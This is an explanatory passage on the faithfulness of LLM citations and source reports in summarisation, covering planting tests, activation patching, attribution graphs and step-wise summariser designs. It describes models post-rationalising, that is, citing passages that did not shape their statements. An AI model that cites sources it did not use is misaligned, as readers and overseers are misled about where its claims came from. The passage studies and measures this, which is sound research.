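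### Three ways to get a source for a sentence

A system can write the whole summary and then add citations in a separate step. For each sentence, a program searches the source for a matching passage and attaches it as a citation. Like other matching tools, the program has no information about how the model wrote the text, so Wallat and colleagues call such citations "unfaithful to the model by design".

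A model can also write citations as part of the summary, as in *sui-1* (Droste, Harries and colleagues, 2026). A program labels every source sentence with an eight-character code, and the model writes the relevant code after each claim. The researchers trained sui-1 on about 22,000 examples from a more capable model. A judge model checked its summaries for factual accuracy, coverage, specificity, format and instruction-following. Sui-1 passed 84% of the checks, compared with 50% for the model it was fine-tuned from, but both scored 90.5% for factual accuracy. None of the checks tested whether a cited sentence had influenced the claim. Another model chose the citations in the training examples, so sui-1 could learn where citations belong without learning to report which sentences it had used.

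Language models write from left to right, so a citation that follows a claim cannot have affected the claim's wording. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), for example, prompts the model to write the full summary first and then list up to three supporting source sentences for each summary sentence. The citations are part of the same response, but the model chooses them for text it has already written. Unlike a separate search program, the model still has access to the internal states it computed while writing that text.

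After the summary is complete, a user can also ask the model about a particular statement in it. The model replies with new text, which may or may not draw on the internal states it computed while writing the summary.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two approaches, mostly using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On one collection of questions, the best method that added citations afterwards found 75% of the reference citations, compared with 37% for the best method that wrote them with the answer. On a collection of factual claims, 94% of the citations written with the text were correct, compared with 75% of those added afterwards, but the citations written with the text covered far fewer claims. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards in most high-stakes work. That may be good advice for helping readers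 check a text, but the study measured only whether citations were correct and complete, so it gives no reason to treat them as explanations of how the model wrote the text.

### What makes a citation faithful

According to Wallat and colleagues, a citation is faithful only if the cited document supports the statement, was given to the model, and had a causal effect on the statement. Support and influence can occur separately, as the table illustrates with claims from sentences A and B. The table assumes that we know what influenced the model.

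| | The cited passage influenced the claim | The cited passage did not influence the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **It supports the claim** | "The top floor will close", taken from S1 and citing S1 | "Built in 1889", recalled from training and citing S1 |
| **It does not support the claim** | "Will close for six weeks", based on S2 and citing S2, which gives only an expected duration | "Paris", recalled from training and citing S4 |

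Only the top-left citation is faithful. The top-right citation shows post-rationalisation, in which a model cites a passage that agrees with its statement but did not cause the model to make it.

As with summaries, some researchers use "faithful" to mean only "supported". *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) scores citations this way, so its high faithfulness scores are not evidence that the cited sources influenced the model's output.

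Influence is harder to test than support. Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is abstract, and it does not specify how large the causal effect must be. They propose two consequences to look for. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same statement another way, such as from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same. The first consequence is hard to refute because a change in how the model reached the statement may not show in the output, and their experiment tests the second.

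Another approach is to remove each document in turn and compare the effect on the output with the list of citations. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) did this for a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. A 3-billion-parameter model received ten documents and could cite at most two. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect on the output, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed it noticeably.

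The labelling method partly guaranteed this kind of result. A document counted as influential if its effect was at least the median and also exceeded a minimum. When the median is above that minimum, at least five of the ten documents must count as influential, and at least three of those must be uncited. The measure also counted changes in wording, so a document could seem influential even if removing it only changed the phrasing. Faizan and Alharthi did not run the removal test on the rest of their 7,405 questions, so the example illustrates a possible mismatch but does not show how common it is.

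### The planting test

To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested whether they could attract a citation by planting a few words in the wrong document. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. The test had four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenters take a short cited statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
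3. The model answers the question again.
4. The experimenters check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The planted words averaged only two to four tokens and usually stated no fact on their own. A model that chose citations by reading for meaning should therefore ignore them. The results depended on where the words went:

| Passage that received the planted words | How often the model cited it |
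|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract gives the highest of these figures as "up to 57% of the citations". This is the rate at which planted words attracted a citation in one condition. The experiment did not measure what share of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful.

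The original statement reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the percentages seem to cover only those answers. If all the others counted as failures to attract a citation, the 57% would fall to about 36% to 40%.

### The missing control

An edited passage may attract a citation for reasons other than the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control run for each case, which used the same passages without the planted words. They then subtracted one rate from the other:

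$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

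The control mattered most when the planted words went into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. When any citation of the passage counted, the control rate was 100%, because the experimenters had chosen these passages for being cited by the model. Planting reduced the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, to between 79% and 90%. Without the control, that raw rate would have looked like strong evidence of post-rationalisation. The artefact disappeared when only citations attached to the matching sentence counted. The effect was then 11 to 20 points, although only one of the four datasets had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

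This finding does not necessarily undermine the 55% for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the planted statement.

The control rate was zero for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. Removing the planted words restored the original input, and the model always chose its most likely next token, so it repeated its original answer. The table gives the percentage of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage in this condition. The last three models in the table are search agents trained from the base model with rewards for correct final answers.

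| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The base model's rate ranged from 2.9% to 14.8% across the four datasets, so a result from one dataset does not reliably predict the result on another. RAGTruth uses ordinary web pages and has longer answers, while the other three use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference mattered.

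The control subtracted nothing in this condition, so it does not explain why these rates are so far below 57%. The format probably accounts for some of the gap. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so the altered passage could be added to the original citation, whereas in the newer test it had to replace that citation. The tests also differed in their models, planted words and treatment of changed answers.

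Rewarding correct answers did not make citations more resistant to planted words. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no reliable difference from the base model on any dataset. R-Search had a higher rate on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, at 3 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since the rewards did not depend on which passage an agent cited. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, so it does not rule out a small improvement. The agents had learned to run their own searches, but here they received five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, and planted words might affect its citations differently when it can search.

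### What a moved citation proves

When a citation moves to planted words, the model's choice of citation must depend partly on surface matches. But the model may still have used the passage it originally cited.

Suppose a model writes sentence A and cites S2 for "six weeks". An experimenter then adds "close for six weeks" to the end of S3, the sentence about the unions, and the model cites S3 instead. The model may have taken the duration from S2 in both runs and then chosen a citation by matching words, in which case only the first citation would be correct. To find out whether S2 affected sentence A, the experimenter would have to delete S2 or change the duration it gives.

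A citation that stays in place doesn't prove faithfulness either. If the model recalled 1889 from training and then carefully searched the source for a sentence that supports the date, it would cite S1 and ignore stray words elsewhere. It would then pass the planting test even though S1 had not influenced what it wrote. The test measures how a model chooses its citations, but provides much less evidence about where its statements come from.

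Planting also puts the model's words into the source, so Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this reading was reasonable. The reading fits poorly when the planted text is a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the", and better when the text makes a complete claim. The planted words may also influence the answer. Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes planting does not change which parts of the input the model relies on, and that verifying this would require looking at the model's internal states.

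Formatting can also affect how often a model cites one of two passages that support a statement equally well. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, gave GPT-5.4 pairs of web pages that contained the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair as continuous prose and again with headings and lists, keeping its claims the same. GPT-5.4 cited the structured version an average of 0.5 more times per answer. It was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to cite that version at all, but this difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the model wrote a new answer each time, the experiment does not show whether it used the structured version more or only cited it more.

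When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. An experimenter who changes a source once and sees a citation change therefore needs to know how often it would have changed anyway. The Qwen experiment avoided this problem by having the model always choose the most likely token, but most people use models with some randomness.

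### How one model chooses whether to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what triggers a citation. They gave the model a one-sentence document and a question, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In a second run, the document was a similar sentence about something else.

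They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. If the copied part matters for citing, the model's preference should shift towards what it did in the other run. They measured this preference as the difference d between the model's scores for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one:

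$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

For example, if d is 4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and 0 after patching, the score is 4/8 = 0.5, which means the patch restored half the difference.

The process seemed to begin with a match between names. In the first layer, the model added information to "Uganda" where it appeared in the document, and later passed this to "Uganda" in the question. The question had the same words in both runs, but copying the internal state at that one word was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no component could reliably produce a citation by itself.

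The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on its citation. If the model had cited the document because it took the answer from that document, van Dort and Heuss would have expected this state to be central. They conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues and may run in parallel with answering.

The first part of that conclusion has good support. When the researchers increased the strength of the components they had identified by 20%, the model produced more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with little effect on its answers. The second part is more speculative because they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not check whether answering and citing overlap. The documents also allow another explanation, because only the relevant one named Uganda, and matching names was therefore enough to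 recognise relevance. Testing the model on a document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would show whether it cites based on the name alone.

The study covers one fairly small model and short factual answers. A request for a summary usually doesn't include a question with names that the model could match to the source, so a summariser may choose its citations differently.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, studied a task closer to summarisation: writing long reports based on up to 15 documents. They examined two Llama models as they wrote each citation number. The models' feed-forward layers, which many researchers associate with stored knowledge, tended to change the internal state more when the cited document supported the sentence. This is evidence against the simple view that wrong citations come from relying too much on memory, though feed-forward layers also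 do more than recall facts. The study counted a citation as correct if the document supported the sentence, so its measurements cannot identify which citations were faithful.

Models can learn to cite sources without relying on them. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports that small chat models put well-formed citation markers in suitable places, but when the researchers removed the cited source, they found that the models' claims did not depend on it.

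### Asking the model where its answer came from

If a model chose its citations only by comparing its finished text with the source, it would have no better evidence about its own process than a reader has. Experiments with direct questions suggest that models can draw on more than this comparison. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) a one-sentence document and a factual question, with instructions to follow the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted their knowledge. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer had come from the document ("context") or from the model's prior knowledge ("knowledge").

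| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Knowledge |

A model could produce these reports by rereading the document and checking whether it contains the answer. To test this, the researchers edited the model's key-value cache, which stores the vectors that attention heads use to retrieve information from earlier tokens. After the model had answered "Tokyo", they deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with the cache of an irrelevant document, then asked about the source. The report never changed in any of the four models. The models could quote the replacement document, so they had access to it but did not base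 their reports on it.

The researchers then swapped the part of the cache that covered the question and answer between runs in which the model had given the same answer after reading different documents. For instance, they gave a run that had answered "Paris" after the sentence about snow that part of the cache from a run that had answered "Paris" after reading that Paris is the capital. The visible words stayed the same, including the sentence about snow, but the report changed from "knowledge" to "context". Every report matched the run that supplied the cache. When the documents were Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97% to 100% did.

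These reports therefore depended on something left over from answering the question. In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues could also change the report by adding a vector to the stored values:

$$V' = V + \alpha d$$

Here d is the average difference between the values in runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one, and α sets the strength and direction of the change. At a strength of 3, the change reversed at least 98.9% of reports, while random vectors of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. When the researchers made the same kind of change while the model was still answering, it switched between the document's answer and its own in 51% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and direction.

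Such steering is weaker evidence than it may seem. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that pushing a model along an internal direction can change its answer even if the unedited model does not use that direction to choose. This objection applies less to the transplants because they used states the model had produced itself. Copying only the part of those states along the fitted directions changed at least 97.9% of the reports.

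This seems to conflict with the idea that models cite by matching names, but the two findings may describe the same thing. In Llama, a word in the question carried information about whether the document had mentioned it, and the transplanted cache also included the question. In three of the four models, swapping only the question's part of the cache changed 75% to 100% of the reports in the single-sentence tests, while swapping only the answer's part changed at most 3%. The cache could therefore preserve a record, formed before the model began writing its answer, that the document contained relevant information. It could also preserve a record of which source the model was about to use, because the question's part extends to the point where the model computes the start of its answer. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the cache records that evidence was available, that the model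 used it, or both.

The difference determines whether the report is accurate. If the document states that Paris is the capital of France but the model answers from memory, it should report "knowledge". If its internal record means only "the document contained this fact", it will wrongly report "context". The date in sentence A raises the same problem.

The experiment did not measure how often the reports were right when both sources contained the answer. It kept only runs in which the answer and the report matched the table, and it had no independent evidence of which source the model used. When the answer could only have come from the document, as with "Tokyo", the models usually reported "context". Most conditions kept 92% to 100% of runs, so the reports were usually right when only one source could have supplied the answer.

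Researchers could test source reports in the harder cases by asking a summariser where it got "1889" and comparing its reply with the result of fact substitution. They would need to ask about single details, because an answer of "context" or "knowledge" might not be right for all of sentence A.

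## Inspecting the computation and building summarisers with visible steps

When a model reports that "1889" came from the document, its answer depends on an internal record, but the cache experiments could not show what that record contains. Researchers who want to know how a summary came about can either study the model's internal computation or build a summariser that works in separate steps and keeps the result of each one.

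### What an explanation of the process has to answer

For sentences A and B, a full explanation would answer four questions:

- Why did the model use S1, S2 and S4 and leave out S3?
- Why did it put the closure, the date and the duration into one sentence?
- Why did it drop "expects" and write "the Paris landmark"?
- What change to the source or the instruction would have led to a different summary?

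The last question matters because very different processes can give the same result on one source. Suppose one summariser always uses the first two sentences and the last, while another selects whatever affects visitors. Both would use S1, S2 and S4, and both could write A and B. If an editor swapped S3 and S4, only the first summariser would report the union complaint.

The example leads to an argument about comparing a summary with its source:

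1. An explanation of the process has to distinguish between ways of selecting, combining and wording content that would produce different summaries in other conditions.
2. A comparison gives the same result for every process that could have produced this summary from this source, as the argument from identical outputs established.
3. Some of those processes would produce different summaries in other conditions.
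4. A comparison therefore cannot explain the process.

One objection is that explanations come at several levels, and many people don't need one about the model's internals. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates three questions about internals: whether a model encodes a property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm connects the input to the behaviour. A behavioural account describes what a model does across many inputs, which can be enough even though it answers none of these questions.

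For example, *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) has models summarise texts at different lengths, assuming that they drop the least important information first. The models prioritised information in a consistent order as the summaries got shorter, and models from different families largely agreed. If a model's ten-word summary of the news item kept the refunds but left out the date, a publisher would have some evidence that the model ranks the refunds above the date. Such evidence may be enough for the publisher to choose a summariser.

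The objection is right about what counts as an explanation, but comparing one summary with one source is still not enough to provide one. A behavioural account requires many summaries, written under deliberately varied conditions, and is reliable only for conditions like those tested. If every test article had its visitor information in the first two sentences and the last, the two invented summarisers would look identical, and nobody could predict how they would differ on a meeting transcript.

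### Activation patching

Activation patching, which van Dort and Heuss used to study citations, tests whether a particular part of a model carries a particular piece of information. To find out how "six" reached sentence A, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write two versions of the news item that differ in one word, so that S2 gives six weeks in one and eight weeks in the other.
2. Run the model on the "six" version as far as "will close for", and save its internal states.
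3. Run the "eight" version, but replace the output of one attention head at one position with the saved output.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "eight" to "six".

If the patch raised the probability of "six" from 0.02 to 0.60, that head's output would carry much of the information about the duration. The two inputs need to differ only in the part under study, as *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, or the patch could transfer something else as well.

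A patch can also change the output for uninteresting reasons, so it needs controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the suspected group. The other uses saved states from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different words. The original patch must have a larger effect than either control.

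A circuit is a group of model components that together produce a behaviour. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a circuit as faithful if the model still performs the task when every connection outside the circuit is corrupted. Testing each connection separately can take thousands of runs, but a gradient-based method approximates the results with two forward passes and one backward pass.

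Even simple behaviours can involve many components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that accounting for 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task required 61 attention heads. Further training that made the model's attention sparser reduced the number to 9.

The most informative experiments separate one function from another. In *Translation Heads* (2026), researchers disabled 1% of the attention heads in Gemma-3-12B as it translated English into French. Without one set of heads, the model mixed French with other languages, while without another it still wrote French but lost part of the meaning. The equivalent for summaries would be one set of heads that affects which facts the model includes and another that affects how accurately it states them.

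How a model selects facts is harder to study this way than how it copies a number, because the researcher needs a pair of inputs that lead the model to choose different facts. The researcher could keep the source the same and ask for a summary "for visitors" in one run and "for inspectors" in the other. Patching could then locate where in the model the intended reader affects whether the summary mentions the unions. It would not explain why the model left them out when the instruction named no reader.

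### Attribution graphs

Patching usually tests a few components at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers introduced a method that tries to map the steps leading to one output word. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's feed-forward layers, using units called features that people can interpret more easily. They then run a prompt through the model with the transcoder in place of those layers and draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible output words, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Its connections show how strongly each node directly affects the others.

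A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so it needs testing. *circuit-tracer*, an open tool for drawing such graphs, lets a researcher change a feature's value and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In a common test case, a model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Given Dallas, it could first identify Texas and then recall Austin, in which case the graph should contain a group of features for Texas. Grouping features by hand is slow, so Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group them in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. A graph for "Paris" in sentence B might similarly run from "Eiffel Tower" in S1, through features for the tower's location, to the output. That would be direct evidence of how the source and the model's memory combined to produce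 the word.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. The company's researchers estimated that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

Another limitation is that the replacement model keeps the original attention patterns fixed, according to *Paper of the Day*, a short account of the research. A graph can therefore show what a head carried from S2, but not why the head attended to S2 rather than S3. This matters for summaries because a model may select much of the content through attention.

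Other researchers use the same name for coarser graphs. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), each node is the model's whole representation of one token at one layer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses only the words of the prompt and the output as nodes. These graphs show which positions influenced which, but not what information passed between them.

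### A claimed summarisation circuit

Few internal studies concern summarisation itself. Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, compared GPT-2 before and after training on CNN/DailyMail summaries. One measure was the entropy of each head's attention weights:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

Entropy is high when an attention head spreads its attention widely. Four equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. After training, entropy had fallen in 62% of heads. Mishra interprets this as a shift towards selecting important information, and identifies a "summarization circuit" mainly in layers 2, 3 and 5.

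To test the idea, Mishra used LoRA, a technique that trains small added components, on those three layers only. This model scored 0.182 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.148 for standard LoRA training and 0.186 for training the whole model. But the targeted version also used a different learning rate and batch size, and Mishra did not test any other set of three layers. The improvement could have come from the new settings, or from training fewer layers, regardless of which ones.

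The paper is also inconsistent about where the changes occurred. Some passages place the largest changes in layers 5 to 8, but the two heads whose attention changed most are in layers 6 and 10, outside the proposed circuit.

Even a consistent pattern of changes would not identify a mechanism, because training may alter attention heads that have little effect on the output and barely change heads that are essential to it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a machine translation experiment in which researchers removed each of a model's 48 heads, one at a time. Some heads with readable attention patterns were dispensable, and some with obscure patterns were critical.

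A readable pattern can also have several explanations. Mishra found an attention head that learned to attend to the first sentence of each paragraph, and describes it as tracking the document's structure. In news articles, those sentences also tend to contain the main facts, so the head may be responding to position, importance or something else. Mishra acknowledges that limited computing resources ruled out causal tracing. Without it, the study shows that training changed GPT-2's attention, but not that the changed heads form a circuit for summarising.

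The most important errors may not arise in attention, either. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) contrasts translation with summarisation. A translation model that invents content has usually stopped attending to the source almost entirely, which attention weights can reveal. A summariser often attends to the right source words but infers more than they establish. For example, it might read S2 and write "will close for six weeks".

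### Which components depend on a source sentence

A more direct approach combines removal with a look inside the model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use leave-one-out removal, but instead of tracking only the words the model wrote, they compare its predictions over the whole vocabulary. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and 1 bit when they have nothing in common. The score for a source sentence c is the total over the response's tokens:

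$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{JSD}\big(P(r_j \mid C, Q)\,\|\,P(r_j \mid C_{\setminus c}, Q)\big)$$

Here C is the source, Q is the question and r_j is the jth token of the response. On three collections of questions, the top-scoring sentence matched the labelled sentence more often than with ContextCite and other methods, by about 10.7% on average. The labels mark sentences that contain the answer, so this comparison measures how well the method finds supporting evidence. On the longest documents, which average 94 sentences, the method needs about three times as many runs as ContextCite does when it uses 32 runs.

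Li and colleagues then removed the top-scoring sentence and looked for the components whose output changed most. They used the logit lens, which converts the output of an attention head or a feed-forward layer directly into predictions for the next word. The attention heads that changed most were mainly in the higher layers, and the feed-forward layers that changed most were mainly the middle and higher ones.

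When they disabled the ten highest-ranked heads, the responses changed by a JSD of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random result varied by 0.76 either way, so some random sets probably changed the responses as much as the chosen one did. A second test, on 200 questions, is more convincing. They turned down the top-ranked components of Qwen2-7B whenever these seemed to push the model away from the answer. The share of responses that contradicted a correct passage fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, but only to 12.7% when they turned down random components.

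They also ranked the layers by a second measure, which estimates how much each layer moves the model towards its final wording, and correlated each of the two rankings with their average. This check is weaker evidence, because a ranking will usually correlate with an average that includes it.

In one example, the source stated that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", and Qwen2-1.5B answered that a mosquito has two wings. Removing that source sentence affected the prediction of "two" more than that of any other word, and the logit lens showed "two" becoming much more probable after a feed-forward layer near the end of the model. This suggests when the model selected the word, but does not show how it turned "pair" into "two".

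### How far the internal methods reach

Most internal studies use small models or short texts, and often both. The table includes two more studies that use attribution graphs, *ADAG* (2026) and *CodeCircuit* (2026).

| Study | Models | Task and text |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | News summaries, with articles cut at 1,024 tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2 and Gemma2 (1.5 to 9 billion) | Questions about texts averaging 100 to 1,754 words |
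| *ADAG* | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B | Questions about capitals, harmful medical advice and addition |
| *CodeCircuit* | Gemma-2-2B | Code, with prompts of up to 550 characters |

The four-sentence news item has about 225 characters, so it would fit within the limit in the last row. An average CNN/DailyMail article, at 766 words, would be too long.

Coarser graphs can cover more text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages a model's features over each turn of a conversation, which keeps a graph of 14 turns to at most 7,168 nodes. In every case in a test on system prompts, the graphs gave a paragraph more of the credit when the user's question was relevant to it than when the question was neutral. A similar method might identify which paragraphs of a long report influenced its summary, but it would be too coarse to explain why the summary dropped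 a single word such as "expects".

### Selecting passages before writing

Instead of trying to read a model's internal steps, a developer can make the system work in steps that people can read. The system that rewrites the occams extract does this with whole sentences. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, developed a more detailed procedure, which might handle the news item like this:

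1. Select passages from the source: "will close its top floor", "expects the work to take six weeks" and "Tickets already sold will be refunded".
2. Group the passages by sentence, with the first two in one group and the third in another.
3. Write the sentences in order, each from its own group and the sentences already written.

In the last step, the model chooses each new sentence to maximise

$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_{1:i}, C_{i+1})$$

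where s_{1:i} is the summary so far and C_{i+1} is the next group of passages. The selected passages also serve as citations.

These records help locate an error. If the summary states that the floor "will close for six weeks" and the selected passage includes "expects", the model dropped the qualifier while writing. If the selected passage is only "six weeks", the model dropped the qualifier while selecting.

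Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini on summaries of several documents. They compared it with ALCE, which prompts the model to cite whole documents as it writes. People took 22 seconds to check a text against the selected passages and 47 seconds against ALCE's citations. But the passages fully supported 79.9% of sentences, while ALCE's documents supported 89.3%.

The passages partly supported about 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences, and the missing details were often in the rest of the source sentence or in the next one. The prompt marks the passages within the documents, so it also includes the surrounding text, and the writing model had evidently used some of it. The formula therefore describes a tighter restriction than the system enforces. The version that people tested was even less restricted because it planned and wrote all the sentences in a single response.

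The method also needs several calls to the model, which makes it slower and more expensive than writing a summary directly, and a mistake in one step can carry over into the next.

### Writing a program for each sentence

A stricter system gives the writing model nothing except the sentences it is supposed to use. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, have GPT-4o read the source and write a short program for each sentence of the output. For the news item, the programs might be:

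```
fusion(S1, S2, instruction="Say what will close and for how long")
compression(S4, instruction="Focus on the refunds")
```

Separate calls to GPT-4o then carry out the operations. Fusion merges sentences, compression shortens a sentence, and paraphrase rewords one. Each call receives only the listed sentences and the instruction. S3 is not in either program, so its text cannot reach the calls that write the summary.

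The planning model could still put content into the instructions, because it has read the whole source and writes them freely. For example, an instruction to "mention that the tower is in Paris" would add a fact that neither S1 nor S2 contains, though a reader could see this in the program.

The table compares GenerationPrograms with ALCE on summaries of several news articles. Both cite individual sentences. The citation score reflects both whether the cited sentences fully support the statement and whether each citation is accurate.

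| | ALCE | GenerationPrograms |
|---|---|---|
| Citation score | 55.2 | 90.0 |
| Sentences without a citation | 32.4% | 0% |
| ROUGE-L | 20.0 | 19.3 |

An entailment model calculated the citation score, so the score measures whether the cited sentences support the output. The evidence that those sentences influenced the output comes from the system's design, because the model call that wrote the output received no other sentences.

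Wan and colleagues also checked the individual operations on two collections of questions. Depending on the operation, 92% to 96% of the outputs followed from the input sentences on the first collection, and 83% to 90% on the second. A correct program can therefore still produce an incorrect sentence. Because each operation is separate, the system can redo only the ones that fail, which made up 4.5% of operations on the first collection.

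With the extra steps, an answer took 12.7 seconds on average, compared with 3.7 for ALCE. Redoing the failed operations brought this to 14.5 seconds. Applying a similar correction to ALCE took 30 seconds, because ALCE had to generate the whole answer five times.

### Writing from a list of highlights

*Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (Du, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler procedure for long documents. A model first lists 30 key sentences from the source. In a new session, the same model receives the document and the list and is told to focus only on the listed points.

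They tested this on 300 US government reports, using two automatic measures of support, SummaC and FActScore. FActScore splits the summary into facts and has GPT-4o mini check each one.

| Model | SummaC, direct summary | SummaC, with highlights | FActScore, direct summary | FActScore, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 65.7 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0 | 65.7 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
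| Qwen3-32B | 48.1 | 60.8 | 90.3 | 90.0 |

The large gains are all in SummaC, and FActScore rose clearly only for Llama. SummaC compares pairs of sentences, so a summary that follows the wording of particular source sentences is likely to score well. Some of the SummaC gain may therefore reflect closer copying.

Much of the improvement also came from having any reasonable list of sentences. When LexRank rather than the model chose the sentences for Qwen3-8B, SummaC still rose to 59.0. On meeting transcripts, Du and colleagues found no comparable gain in SummaC, though FActScore rose for all three models.

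They also tried lists chosen by ContextCite. For one meeting about the design of a remote control, the list included "Mm-hmm", "Yeah" and "Cool, I'm gonna go and sit on my own". ContextCite may have misestimated the effect of these remarks, or they may really have affected the probabilities, but either way they make a poor plan. ContextCite also took about 10 hours on four processors to choose the lists for the government reports, while writing the highlights and summaries took 30 to 60 minutes on two.

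The model's own highlights were more informative, partly because it rewrote the transcript instead of quoting it. Because of this rewriting, the plan can contain errors too. According to one highlight, the marketing representative "suggested a wind-up remote". But in the printed extract, a designer mentions dynamos and the representative asks whether that means a wind-up one.

### Whether the writer follows the plan

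How much a plan explains depends on what else the writing model could have used.

| System | What people can inspect | What the writing model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute First | Selected passages and their grouping | The passages, marked within their documents |
| GenerationPrograms | Sentences, operations and instructions | Only the listed sentences and the instruction |
| Highlight-guided | A list of key points | The whole document and the list |

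In the highlight-guided system, the model could ignore the list of highlights and summarise the document as usual. Du and colleagues measured the quality of the summaries but not how closely they followed the highlights. An experimenter could measure this by editing the list. If deleting the highlight about refunds removed refunds from the summary, and adding S3 introduced the unions, the list would be guiding the content. If neither edit changed the summary, the list would be a plausible explanation that had no effect on what the model wrote.

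The same test is easy to run on GenerationPrograms. Replacing fusion(S1, S2) with paraphrase(S1) and rerunning that step would show what the sentence looks like without S2. However, a model given S1 could still produce 1889 from its training instead of copying it from S1.

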